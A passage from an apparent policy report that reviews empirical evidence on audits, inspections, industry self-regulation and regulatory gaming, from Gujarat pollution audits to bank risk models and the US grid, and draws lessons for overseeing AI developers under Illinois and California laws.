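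Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water, but they called these numbers far from definitive. They also warned that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat adopted much of the reform. Its revised scheme of January 2015 assigns auditors at random, fixes their fees in advance and has academic auditors recheck their work, according to 3ie, which partly funded the evaluation. India's national Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random and bar them from auditing projects in which they have a financial or family interest, as Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit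 Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

### Why doubling inspections did little

If private auditors are unreliable, a government could send more of its own inspectors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested this in Gujarat at the same time as the audit reform. They doubled the inspection rate at half of 960 plants, a sample that included the 473 from the audit experiment. Before the experiment, the average plant received about 1.2 inspections a year. A lottery determined which plants in the treatment group got the extra visits, so the regulator's staff could not choose where to go.

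The extra inspections did little to reduce pollution. In the control group, 61 per cent of readings were within the limits. According to the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018), doubling inspections raised this share by 3.7 percentage points, an estimate only weakly distinguishable from zero. The share of readings below twice, five times or ten times the limit did not change significantly, so there is no sign that the worst polluters polluted less. Another regression in the supplement shows an effect on average pollution close to zero.

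The researchers checked several possible explanations. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which plants were in the treatment group, and the records suggest that they treated both groups alike when the findings were similar. About 18 per cent of plants dropped out before the final survey, mostly because they had closed, but extra inspections did not make plants more likely to drop out.

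The inspectors seem to have visited the wrong plants. Random visits found fewer extreme violators than visits the regulator chose itself, and the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violators. An inspector who finds a plant slightly over the limit will often just send a letter, which gives the manager little reason to buy a filter. Reminder letters, which the researchers tested shortly before the final survey, also had no significant effect.

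The experiment added inspections and also took away the inspectors' choice of where to make them. To separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model of the regulator and used the experiment to estimate parts of it. In the model, half of plants receive less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may receive ten. Inspections that the regulator chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure comes from a simulation, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment's direct result.

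There is also direct evidence that the regulator's staff had some knowledge of which plants polluted most. The researchers did not share their final pollution readings with the regulator. Still, control plants that they had found polluting at more than five times the limit received 0.67 more inspections over the next year than those within the limit, compared with an average of 1.4. This held after allowing for the regulator's own recent readings, so its staff must have had other information. But they were often wrong about which plants were dirty, and the model suggests that better monitoring would reduce pollution.

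These results support giving inspectors some discretion, at least in an agency like this one. But an inspector who can choose whom to visit can also spare a friend or ask for a bribe. Choosing some visits at random would make such favours harder to guarantee, but inspectors would find fewer serious violations per visit.

One case from the regulator's files shows how much work can follow an inspection. Inspectors visited a plant in September 2008, and in January 2009 the regulator ordered it to close. The plant installed pollution-control equipment 16 days later. Inspectors returned twice and apparently found the equipment inadequate, and the regulator ordered another closure in May. The plant then changed its production process, and the regulator lifted the order in late June, more than nine months after the September visit. An agency that doubled its visits but lacked the staff for this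 follow-up would mostly just collect more pollution readings.

Better data can fail in the same way. In a later Gujarat trial, plants installed devices that measure emissions continuously, and those in the treatment group sent the results to the regulator. A report on the trial (3ie, 2020) suggests that these plants may not have changed their behaviour because the regulator could not yet use the data to punish anyone. The control plants also had the devices, which may have changed their behaviour and hidden part of any effect.

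### Workplace inspections in California

Random inspections worked better in California, where the workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, conducts some of its inspections at random instead of waiting for accidents or complaints. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly selected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. The agency had made the random selection for its own purposes, and the researchers chose the comparison workplaces afterwards by matching. They then compared how the two groups changed over time, according to a U.S. Department of Labor review of the study.

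Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival. This does not rule out a small loss of jobs, because 818 workplaces may be too few to reveal one.

The injury figures came from the workers' compensation system, HealthDay reported, so the study didn't depend on what managers told the inspectors. Managers could still have discouraged workers from claiming. But small claims are probably the easiest to discourage, so if that explained the fall in injuries, the average cost of the remaining claims should have risen. Instead, total costs fell by a larger percentage than injuries did, and the average cost of an injury fell by almost a fifth. Compensation costs vary widely from year to year, so this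 suggests, but does not prove, that firms reported honestly.

Random visits may have worked better here than in Gujarat for two reasons, though neither study tested these explanations. First, employers save money when fewer workers get hurt, so they may welcome an inspector pointing out a missing machine guard, whereas a factory that cleans its waste water bears the cost while people downstream get most of the benefit. Second, the Gujarat plants already received regular inspections, so their managers may have learned nothing new from another one.

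The California sample consisted of single-plant firms, according to Harvard's summary of the study (2012). Large companies with their own safety departments might have less to learn from an inspector, or might be better at preparing for one.

### Which part of the audit reform worked?

The Gujarat audit experiment supports a package in which an outsider picks the auditor, the client does not control the fee, and someone rechecks the work. It can't show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got the same package. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to reliably test random assignment alone on one group and rechecks alone on another.

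They also expected the parts to depend on each other. An auditor who was paid more but not supervised could simply keep the money. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with rechecks. And a randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory work would still be tempted to invent readings. There is little evidence on the individual parts.

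| Part of the reform | Gaming it should prevent | Evidence on its separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | Shopping for a lenient auditor | None |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | Paying for a favourable result, or paying too little for real tests | None, although extra income alone can't explain why the same firm reported differently for the two groups |
| Random rechecks | Invented readings | Tentative: at control plants, audit firms with a recent recheck reported more accurately |
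| Bonus for accuracy | Any remaining bias or carelessness | Suggestive: reported pollution jumped when the bonus began |

The evidence is strongest for the bonus. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell during the first year, then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second, when the bonus began. The control group had no similar jump. But every auditor in the reformed group became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else that affected only that group could have caused the jump.

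The experiment also did not test a central pool funded by the companies. The researchers paid for the audits with money raised for the study, so the plants got them free. A government would more likely charge the companies a levy and hire the auditors itself. This would probably preserve the auditors' independence, since no company could withhold its payment after a bad report.

### From hundreds of factories to a few AI developers

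Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat let industrial plants do before the reform. The experiment is a serious warning about that arrangement. Gujarat also had competence requirements and could strike off dishonest auditors, yet its audits were so unreliable that the regulator hardly used them. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but this removes only one of the problems.

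The 80 per cent fall in false reports in Gujarat is a poor guide to what to expect from AI auditors. The Gujarat auditors often cheated crudely, selling a report for less than the tests behind it would have cost. An AI auditor with a large fee and a public reputation may run every test and then interpret an ambiguous result generously. Independent appointment should reduce the temptation to do this, but a recheck would be less likely to expose it.

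Rechecking worked in Gujarat because two teams could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe and compare results. Some AI tests can be rechecked in a similar way. A second team could rerun a set of questions about biological weapons on the same version of a model, with the same tools switched on, and check whether the score is roughly the same. This would catch an auditor who invented the score or tested a weakened model. It wouldn't reveal whether the questions measure the danger, because two teams using the same poor test would reach the same wrong conclusion.

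For the same reason, the accuracy bonus is the part least suited to AI. It requires a trustworthy reading to check the auditor's against, and nobody has one for the chance that a model will escape its developer's control. A bonus for matching a second auditor's opinion might therefore teach auditors to give conventional ones. A bonus limited to the repeatable tests could draw effort away from looking for unlisted dangers, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

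The small number of developers matters more for the research than for the policy. If a regulator randomly split six developers into two groups of three, and the three with assigned auditors all did better than the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. An experiment this small could not detect the modest effects found in California. Catastrophes are also far too rare to count the way Levine and colleagues counted injuries. Researchers could learn more by randomising within companies, for example by choosing at random which of a developer's hundreds of tests a second team repeats.

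An agency can still appoint auditors for six developers, by lottery or otherwise. A shortage of qualified auditors is more likely to be the difficulty. If only three firms can do the work, each developer knows which firms might audit it and can offer other business to all three. AI auditors may also need months to understand a developer's systems. For such complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year, though this gives the auditor more time to grow close to the client.

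They also note that auditors in concentrated markets may have more reputation to protect, but add that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without oversight. The credit rating agencies are an example.

The inspection experiment is harder to apply to AI. A regulator that oversees six developers can visit all of them, so its inspectors would use their discretion to choose which models, tests and records to examine at each. A fixed checklist would resemble Gujarat's random visits, because inspectors would give a trivial model update the same scrutiny as a dangerous new capability. Inspectors should find more problems if they can follow their suspicions, provided they know enough about AI to recognize what is suspicious.

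Honest reports changed behaviour in Gujarat because the regulator was known to shut down the worst offenders. In Illinois, a damning audit leads to a penalty only if the Attorney General sues, and the maximum fine is small for a leading developer. A developer might therefore be able to ignore accurate reports, even from a perfectly independent auditor.

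## Statistical studies of voluntary and enforced rules

Regulators seldom let researchers assign inspectors or auditors at random, so most evidence on safety and environmental standards comes from existing records, such as emissions reports, loan files and satellite images. These records can cover thousands of companies for a decade or more, but without random assignment, the groups researchers compare may have differed from the start.

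### What Responsible Care asked of its members

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme followed the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the programme, Andrew King and Michael Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so one firm's carelessness could damage the reputation of more careful firms.

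The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The program's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company choose its own target. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

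Each year, the chief executive signed the company's assessment of its own progress and sent it to the association. Nobody outside the company had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The early AI safety frameworks were similar in that each company chose its own targets and judged its own progress.

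### Did members pollute less?

As with voluntary audits, careful companies may be the first to join a voluntary programme such as Responsible Care, which would make it look better than it is. But a company with dirty plants might also join because it needs good publicity, which would make the programme look worse. Researchers call this problem self-selection.

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of the toxic chemicals that plants report releasing each year. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry. They then used the difference between actual and predicted emissions to measure how dirty the plant was. This let them compare a large fibre factory with other fibre factories of its size rather than with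 a small producer of industrial gases.

Members of Responsible Care tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than similar firms. From 1990 to 1996 they also improved more slowly, relative to their branch of the industry, than firms outside the programme. King and Lenox then compared each firm with itself over time, to allow for lasting differences between firms, such as an awkward site. Members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This method relies on firms that joined or left the programme, and there were few of them.

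They also compared the years before and after the programme began. The average non-member's annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's rose by less than 2. One possible explanation is that Responsible Care directed public attention to the companies outside it, which then cleaned up faster, so the programme might have done some good without changing its members.

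The study's main weakness is that companies measured and reported their own emissions. If members kept more careful records than other firms, they would have looked dirtier than they were. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that membership made companies worse, but more confident that it had not made them better. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

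Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed self-selection more directly. They looked for instrumental variables, which here are factors that made a company more likely to join but did not otherwise affect pollution at the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical facing local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Since Dow has to cut pollution there anyway, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper, and joining makes all of its plants members, including one in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey should not directly change the Louisiana plant's emissions, so if plants like that one pollute more or less than similar plants outside the programme, membership is the likely reason.

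Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution was falling by about 4 per cent a year across the sample, so membership would have offset roughly four years of that decline.

This estimate assumes that plants don't influence one another. If Dow's engineers learned something in New Jersey and used it in Louisiana, the method would give the wrong answer. The size of the effect also changed between versions of the study. In the draft, which used a smaller sample and measured air pollution per employee, the main estimate was close to zero, with a plausible range from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. Some other calculations in the draft showed rises of 7 to 9 per cent. No version showed that membership reduced pollution on average, but the claim that it increased pollution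 is much less certain.

### A better result for accidents

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable conclusion about safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 per cent.

In the raw figures, however, members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 against 1.12 per 100 plants a year, according to the slides in which Finger and Gamper-Rabindran presented the work. The researchers concluded that members ran more dangerous plants, which would have had even more accidents without the programme. Their instrumental variable was the share of a firm's toxic emissions that federal law already required it to cut. Firms with a high share could join cheaply because they had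 to make those cuts anyway, but the equipment that cleans a plant's exhaust does not prevent falls or tank explosions.

The size of this effect is doubtful. The sample contained only 304 accidents, and the estimate passed only a loose test of statistical significance. The results are also inconsistent. The model implies that without the programme members would have had 4.3 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants a year, but 6.7 of the kinds most closely related to the programme's codes, which are a subset of all accidents. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they estimated that membership prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Matching is simpler, but it can't account for unrecorded differences between the plants.

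If the programme did reduce accidents but not pollution, it was probably because companies bear more of the cost of accidents, as with California's workplace inspections. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran note that fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and that workers have their own reasons to follow safety rules. A chief executive who has to sign a safety report may also give safety more attention, which costs little, whereas cutting pollution often requires new equipment. The law also did not limit some of the chemicals on the register. By the same reasoning, a voluntary AI standard might do more to prevent the theft of a developer's models than to stop customers from using them to hurt strangers.

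### Adding an outside auditor

The industry answered its critics in 2002 by telling the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, members also had to have independent, accredited firms audit their headquarters and plants, and to renew the certificate every three years.

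Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, tested whether certification reduced emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. The basic calculation was:

effect of certification = (change in members' emissions) − (change in other plants' emissions)

If members' average emissions fell from 100 to 80 after certification began, and other plants' fell from 90 to 70, the estimated effect would be zero because both fell by 20. This method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so the researchers also used instrumental variables to allow for self-selection. On average, they found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) also found no significant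 effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

These results may reflect what the auditors checked. Certification required a company to have a system for setting environmental goals and assessing its progress towards them, but did not require any particular level of emissions, as Vidovic and colleagues explain in a 2013 draft. A company with modest goals and good records could pass. Certification may also have had little to add because government rules covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

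Research on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also relies on outside audits, is less discouraging. In two careful studies, certified plants cut their emissions more than others did, so certification may help in some settings. But the annual audit in Illinois resembles Responsible Care certification, because the auditor will mainly check whether a developer followed a plan it wrote itself.

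### When companies keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when a promise of self-regulation leads to real changes. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. Plants were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had promised without an explicit threat of penalties.

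The second result seems to conflict with deterrence theory, which holds that threats improve behaviour. But a company that makes a promise to placate a threatening official may lose interest when the threat passes. A company that volunteers while regulators are watching the whole industry may be more committed, and it knows someone could notice a broken promise. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on companies' own motivation to comply but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

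Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their promises, which is a serious limitation because those plants most need to change. This also makes the effect of threats harder to judge. Regulators probably threaten companies that are already in trouble, which might break their promises even without a threat. Short and Toffel could control for a plant's past record, but not for everything an official knew about the plant.

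King later wrote something similar about industry programmes in general, in an article for the Tuck School of Business. He said that effective ones rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that impartial checks of compliance also seem necessary. The American nuclear industry has both. King and Lenox report that its safety institute has twice given the federal regulator its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the regulator inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

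### When public inspectors replaced peer review

Congress made a similar change to the oversight of American auditors. Accounting firms used to review one another's work. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 replaced these peer reviews with inspections by a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including auditors based abroad.

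The effect is difficult to measure inside the United States, because the law covered all auditors of listed companies and left no similar group without inspections. The board is also supposed to inspect foreign auditors with clients listed in the United States, but some foreign governments do not let its inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign companies whose auditors the board could inspect with those whose auditors it could not, and found that auditors open to inspection did better audits.

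This comparison avoids one kind of self-selection, because governments rather than auditors decided whether to admit the inspectors. But a country that welcomes foreign inspectors may also have stricter courts or more demanding investors. Researchers also can't observe audit quality directly, so they infer it from signs such as how often auditors warn that a struggling client may not survive.

A second study, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, looked at foreign auditors' work for clients in 55 countries. The board did not examine these audits because the clients were not listed in the United States. The audits also improved after an audit firm's first inspection, and by more than they had under the threat of inspection alone. Inspections therefore seem to have changed how the firms worked in general, and not only the files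 an inspector would read. In the earlier example of an AI safety team, by contrast, scoring one task drew effort away from the others.

Investors also appear to have trusted inspected accounts more. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began. This does not prove that the accounts became more accurate. The accounting researcher Nemit Shroff points out that the credibility and quality of accounts nearly always change together, so it is hard to tell the two apart.

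The studies suggest that inspection by a public board, even a flawed one, worked better than accountants reviewing each other. Gipper and colleagues list reasons the change might not have helped, including common problems of public regulators such as scarce resources, political pressure and capture by the industry, and quote a 2010 complaint that the board was "slow to act, veiled in secrecy and weak". None of the studies separates the effect of inspections from the effect of the board's power to punish auditors, so they are evidence only for the two combined.

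### Clean air one day in six

Companies or local officials can still game a publicly enforced rule if they know when they will be tested. Under the Clean Air Act, many air-quality monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a public schedule. A city can therefore meet the national limits by keeping its air clean on those days, however dirty it is on the other five.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to study areas where air monitors run on a six-day cycle. The air was significantly worse on days without monitoring. Weekends can't explain this, because monitored days fall equally often on every day of the week. The difference came from brief cuts in pollution on monitored days. These cuts were larger in periods of high pollution when a city risked breaking pollution limits.

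Local governments may have helped reduce pollution on monitored days. Cities issued more public warnings about air quality on those days, and such warnings can lead people to drive less and factories to postpone dirty work. Each measurement could therefore be accurate, but together they made the air people breathed seem cleaner than it was.

The study's main weakness is that satellites measure haze through the whole depth of the atmosphere, which only approximates the particles people inhale at ground level. Satellites also cannot identify which factory reduced its emissions. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the gaps were largest in parts of California, Montana, southern Texas and the Midwest, and the worst areas tended to have mining and wood-products industries. This pattern suggests, but does not prove, that those industries were responsible.

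Other monitors may have missed the worst days because somebody switched them off. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether gaps in the record coincided with pollution alerts, which local governments base on their own forecasts. They began with a monitor in Jersey City that people suspected officials of shutting down during a traffic jam in 2013, and found that it took 33 per cent fewer samples on alert days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, the researchers found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. This pattern justifies an investigation but does not establish intent, since the hot weather that worsens smog might also cause equipment to fail.

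Random or continuous monitoring would prevent the first kind of gaming. It would do less to prevent the second if the people who run the monitors suffer when the results are bad.

### Official fuel use and real fuel use

Carmakers know the conditions of the laboratory test that determines a car's official fuel consumption, so they can prepare for it, as cities prepare for monitored days. The study of Dutch drivers' fuel records mentioned earlier, by Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee (2021), measured how far official figures diverged from actual fuel use after European governments based standards and taxes on the official figures. For cars of the 2014 model year, the average gap exceeded 50 per cent; at that gap, a car rated at 4 litres per 100 kilometres would have used more than 6.

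Reynaert and Sallee calculated in their summary for the Cato Institute that about 65 per cent of the apparent gains in fuel economy since the policies began were false. If laboratory tests showed a 20 per cent improvement, drivers got about 7 per cent. They valued the missing cuts in carbon emissions across Europe at $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014. The gap between laboratory and road results grew by similar amounts at all the carmakers, so it did not depend on illegal software like Volkswagen's.

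The $1.2 billion figure is based on the assumption that Dutch drivers are typical of European drivers, which is the chief uncertainty. Driving habits also affect fuel use, but they could explain the pattern only if they had changed abruptly at the same time as the policies.

Reynaert and Sallee also found that car buyers probably gained from the gaming on balance. Misleading ratings led some people to choose the wrong car, but gaming the test cost carmakers less than improving the engine, and buyers got much of the saving through lower prices. The damage was to the climate. AI customers also bear little of the harm that a model does to strangers, so they might not complain about gamed safety tests either.

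### Banks that estimated their own risks

Banking rules went further and let banks measure their own risk. Governments require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under rules that Germany introduced in 2007, a large bank could use its own statistical model to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and a lower estimate reduced the capital it needed. If a bank lent €100 million to companies with a 2 per cent chance of default, the rules might require €9 million of capital, but only €7 million if its model put the chance at 1 per cent. Capital is an expensive way to fund loans, so an optimistic model raised profits.

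The reform had a sensible purpose, since the older rules encouraged banks to lend to risky companies. Banks had to hold the same capital against a loan to a safe company as against a loan to a risky one, and the risky company paid more interest. Banks also knew their borrowers better than officials did.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used records of individual German loans to study banks' move from the old system to the new one. Banks systematically underreported risk, and those with more to gain did so more. Large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones. In a 2016 working paper, the same researchers found that the banks' models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. A gap of 1 point would turn the 2 per cent risk in the example above into a reported 1 per cent.

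The study's main weakness is that an honest mistake could produce the same gap. The new system began shortly before the financial crisis, and a model built on data from good years would have underestimated defaults in bad ones. But an honest mistake should not have been larger at the banks that profited more from it. The working paper also found that banks charged higher interest on loans made under the new system, even though they reported less risk on them. The banks seem to have known about the risk and charged borrowers for it, but left it out of the figures that determined their capital.

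The reform was meant to make banks safer, but their total credit risk increased, according to the researchers' summary. They argued that simpler and more transparent rules would work better than making the models more complex.

### What outside scrutiny needs

The studies of self-regulation generally found that companies keep their promises better when an outsider with some power is watching. The evidence is less direct for penalties than for scrutiny, because no study here varied the size of a penalty while keeping everything else the same. Certification did not improve Responsible Care, which suggests that an outside check does little if it covers only a company's procedures.

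The other studies all found gaming under binding rules, so legal force does not end gaming. In each case, the regulated party could predict or control part of the test, and researchers discovered the gaming by using a measure that the party did not control.

| Rule | What the regulated party could predict or control | Measure that revealed the gap | Similar opportunity for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
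| US air-quality limits | The day of the test | Satellite data | Preparing a model for a test on a known date |
| US air-quality limits | Whether the monitor was running | Timing of pollution alerts | Leaving gaps in its own records of how people use a model |
| European fuel ratings | The conditions of the test | Drivers' fuel records | Training a model on known test questions |
| German bank capital | The estimate of risk | Later defaults | Judging how dangerous its own model is |

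The rules may still have been useful. About a third of the measured improvement in fuel economy was real, and none of the studies shows what air quality would have been without the Clean Air Act. But the results suggest that a regulator should expect official figures to look better than reality, and should collect some other measure from the start.

### Are AI frameworks like banks' risk models?

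Like the bank rules, California's SB 53 lets a company that knows more than its regulator assess its own risks. A lower risk rating lets a bank hold less capital against a loan, and it lets a developer release a model sooner or with cheaper safeguards. If developers behave like the German banks, they will tend to settle doubtful judgements in their own favour, especially when a launch is worth a lot of money.

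A supervisor had to approve a bank's model before the bank could use it to calculate capital, and German banks underreported their risks anyway. California does not approve AI developers' frameworks, so developers have more freedom in this respect than the banks did.

The incentives also differ. A bank that lowered its estimate of default automatically saved money through a formula. SB 53 has no such formula, and the developer chooses which safeguards a risk assessment triggers. A developer can therefore save money by reporting a risk accurately but promising little or nothing specific in response, and no check of its estimates would catch this.

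Checking a developer's risk estimates would also be much harder than checking a bank's. Banks make thousands of loans, and enough of them fail each year to show whether a bank's risk model underestimates the risk. If a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that its AI model will contribute to a catastrophe, several years without one would be almost no evidence about whether the true chance is ten times higher. Some narrower claims are easier to test. If a developer says that its safeguards block 99 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons, a regulator with access to usage records could sample them and count the failures.

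AI frameworks have one advantage over bank models, which banks generally keep confidential, in that researchers and competitors can read a published framework and criticise a weak threshold before anything goes wrong. They still can't see the test results that the developer left out.

The main alternative in banking was the leverage ratio, which requires a minimum amount of capital for a bank's total lending, regardless of how risky its models estimate the loans to be. This encourages risky lending, which is why governments adopted the models in the first place. The international rules written after the financial crisis therefore use both, with the leverage ratio as a minimum. An AI law could similarly let developers write their own frameworks but require a few fixed safeguards, such as outside testing before release, for every model above a computing threshold, regardless of the developer's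 own assessment. Those safeguards would sometimes burden a harmless model, and developers would have a reason to stay just below the threshold.

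## Histories of voluntary technical standards that became law

Histories of particular standards can explain why a government turns a voluntary standard into law and what happens to the text in the process, which statistical studies of existing rules can't. Official records document two such changes in detail, one in North American electricity and one in the security of connected devices in the United Kingdom. American boiler rules are an older case.

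### The 2003 blackout

In November 1965 a blackout left 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario without electricity. The power industry responded by forming what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote rules for running the grid. Power companies funded NERC through their dues and voted on its rules, but NERC could not enforce them.

One rule required companies to run their networks so that the loss of any single line or power station would not set off a chain of failures. After such a loss, operators had 30 minutes to prepare for another, if necessary by cutting power to some customers.

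On 14 August 2003, the Ohio utility FirstEnergy failed to respond when a major power line touched an overgrown tree and shut down. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), at 3:05 pm, before the line shut down, the system could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. FirstEnergy's alarm software had already stopped working, so its operators did not realise that they needed to act. Trees disabled two more major lines within the hour, other lines overloaded, and by 4:13 pm most of the Northeast had lost power. The blackout affected about 50 million people and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

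The investigation found seven violations of NERC's rules, four by FirstEnergy and three by the organisations coordinating the regional grid. FirstEnergy had neither returned its system to a safe state within 30 minutes nor warned its neighbours.

But the rules were also weak. Some were so ambiguous that FirstEnergy could read them as allowing unsafe practices, and none set requirements for trimming trees. Regional audits were irregular, and a company that failed one did not have to fix the problem. The Task Force wrote that unclear or lenient standards reflected at least as much on the companies that drafted and voted on them as on NERC.

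Penalties for breaking the existing rules would therefore not have addressed the problem with the trees. The Task Force recommended mandatory standards with penalties, but also clearer standards, a new rule on trees, and funding for NERC that did not depend on the companies it oversaw. It said only that clear, mandatory standards "might have averted" the start of the blackout.

### NERC drafts and FERC approves

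Congress made the standards enforceable in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005. The Act divides the work between an industry body and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent government agency. FERC's *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006) set out how a single organisation could qualify to write and enforce the standards, and FERC then chose NERC.

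A North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standard needs a two-thirds majority in a ballot of registered voters, most of whom represent companies and groups with a stake in the grid. It becomes binding only when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it. FERC can send a draft back or order NERC to address a particular problem, but it cannot write the standard itself.

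FERC used these powers in the first round, when it initially approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC submitted, according to a later notice from FERC (2009). It ordered NERC to improve 56 of those it approved. In January 2008 it approved the first cybersecurity standards while directing NERC to make significant changes, according to FERC's *Cyber and Grid Security* page. Companies therefore had to meet an imperfect rule while NERC improved it, instead of going years without a binding one.

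Six regional bodies do most of the routine checking. They audit companies, carry out spot checks and collect companies' self-reports of violations. Before an audit, they are supposed to assess how much harm the company could do to the wider grid, so they can focus on the greatest risks. FERC investigates serious cases and can audit the regional bodies to check whether their audits are robust. Advocates of AI auditing want a similar "auditor of auditors".

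The 2005 Act allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. After inflation adjustments, the maximum was $1,584,648 in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* (2026), so a 30-day violation could cost about $47.5 million. California's $1 million limit under SB 53 does not expressly increase for each day a violation continues. Grid penalties can be much lower than the maximum because they must be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and take account of the company's efforts to fix it.

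### Has the grid become more reliable?

NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* (2025) reported that transmission outages were becoming shorter and less severe, and that companies were restoring power faster. According to the American Public Power Association (2026), NERC found a year later that the grid had again performed reliably in 2025 but that new risks were reducing its margin for error.

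This is encouraging, but NERC is judging a system it helps run. Companies also bought better equipment and software after 2003, and some would have done so without a law. The lack of another blackout on the same scale is also weak evidence, because 38 years passed between the 1965 and 2003 blackouts under voluntary rules.

Compliance figures are also hard to interpret, because a careful company may report more violations than a careless one. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* reports that the backlog of unresolved violations fell by nearly half that year, but that five cybersecurity standards accounted for more than 800 cases of noncompliance, compared with 89 for the most-reported standard on operations and planning. Companies reported many of these cases themselves, and *Oversight Trends Update* (2026), from WECC, the regional body for the western grid, lists strong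 internal controls among the factors that affect how often companies self-report.

FERC's own audits are more informative because they don't rely on self-reporting. In the 2025 financial year, most of the cybersecurity procedures its staff examined met the standards, though some possible violations and security risks remained, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*. There were no equivalent audits when the standards were voluntary, so these audits cannot show how much the law helped.

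### The cost of letting industry draft

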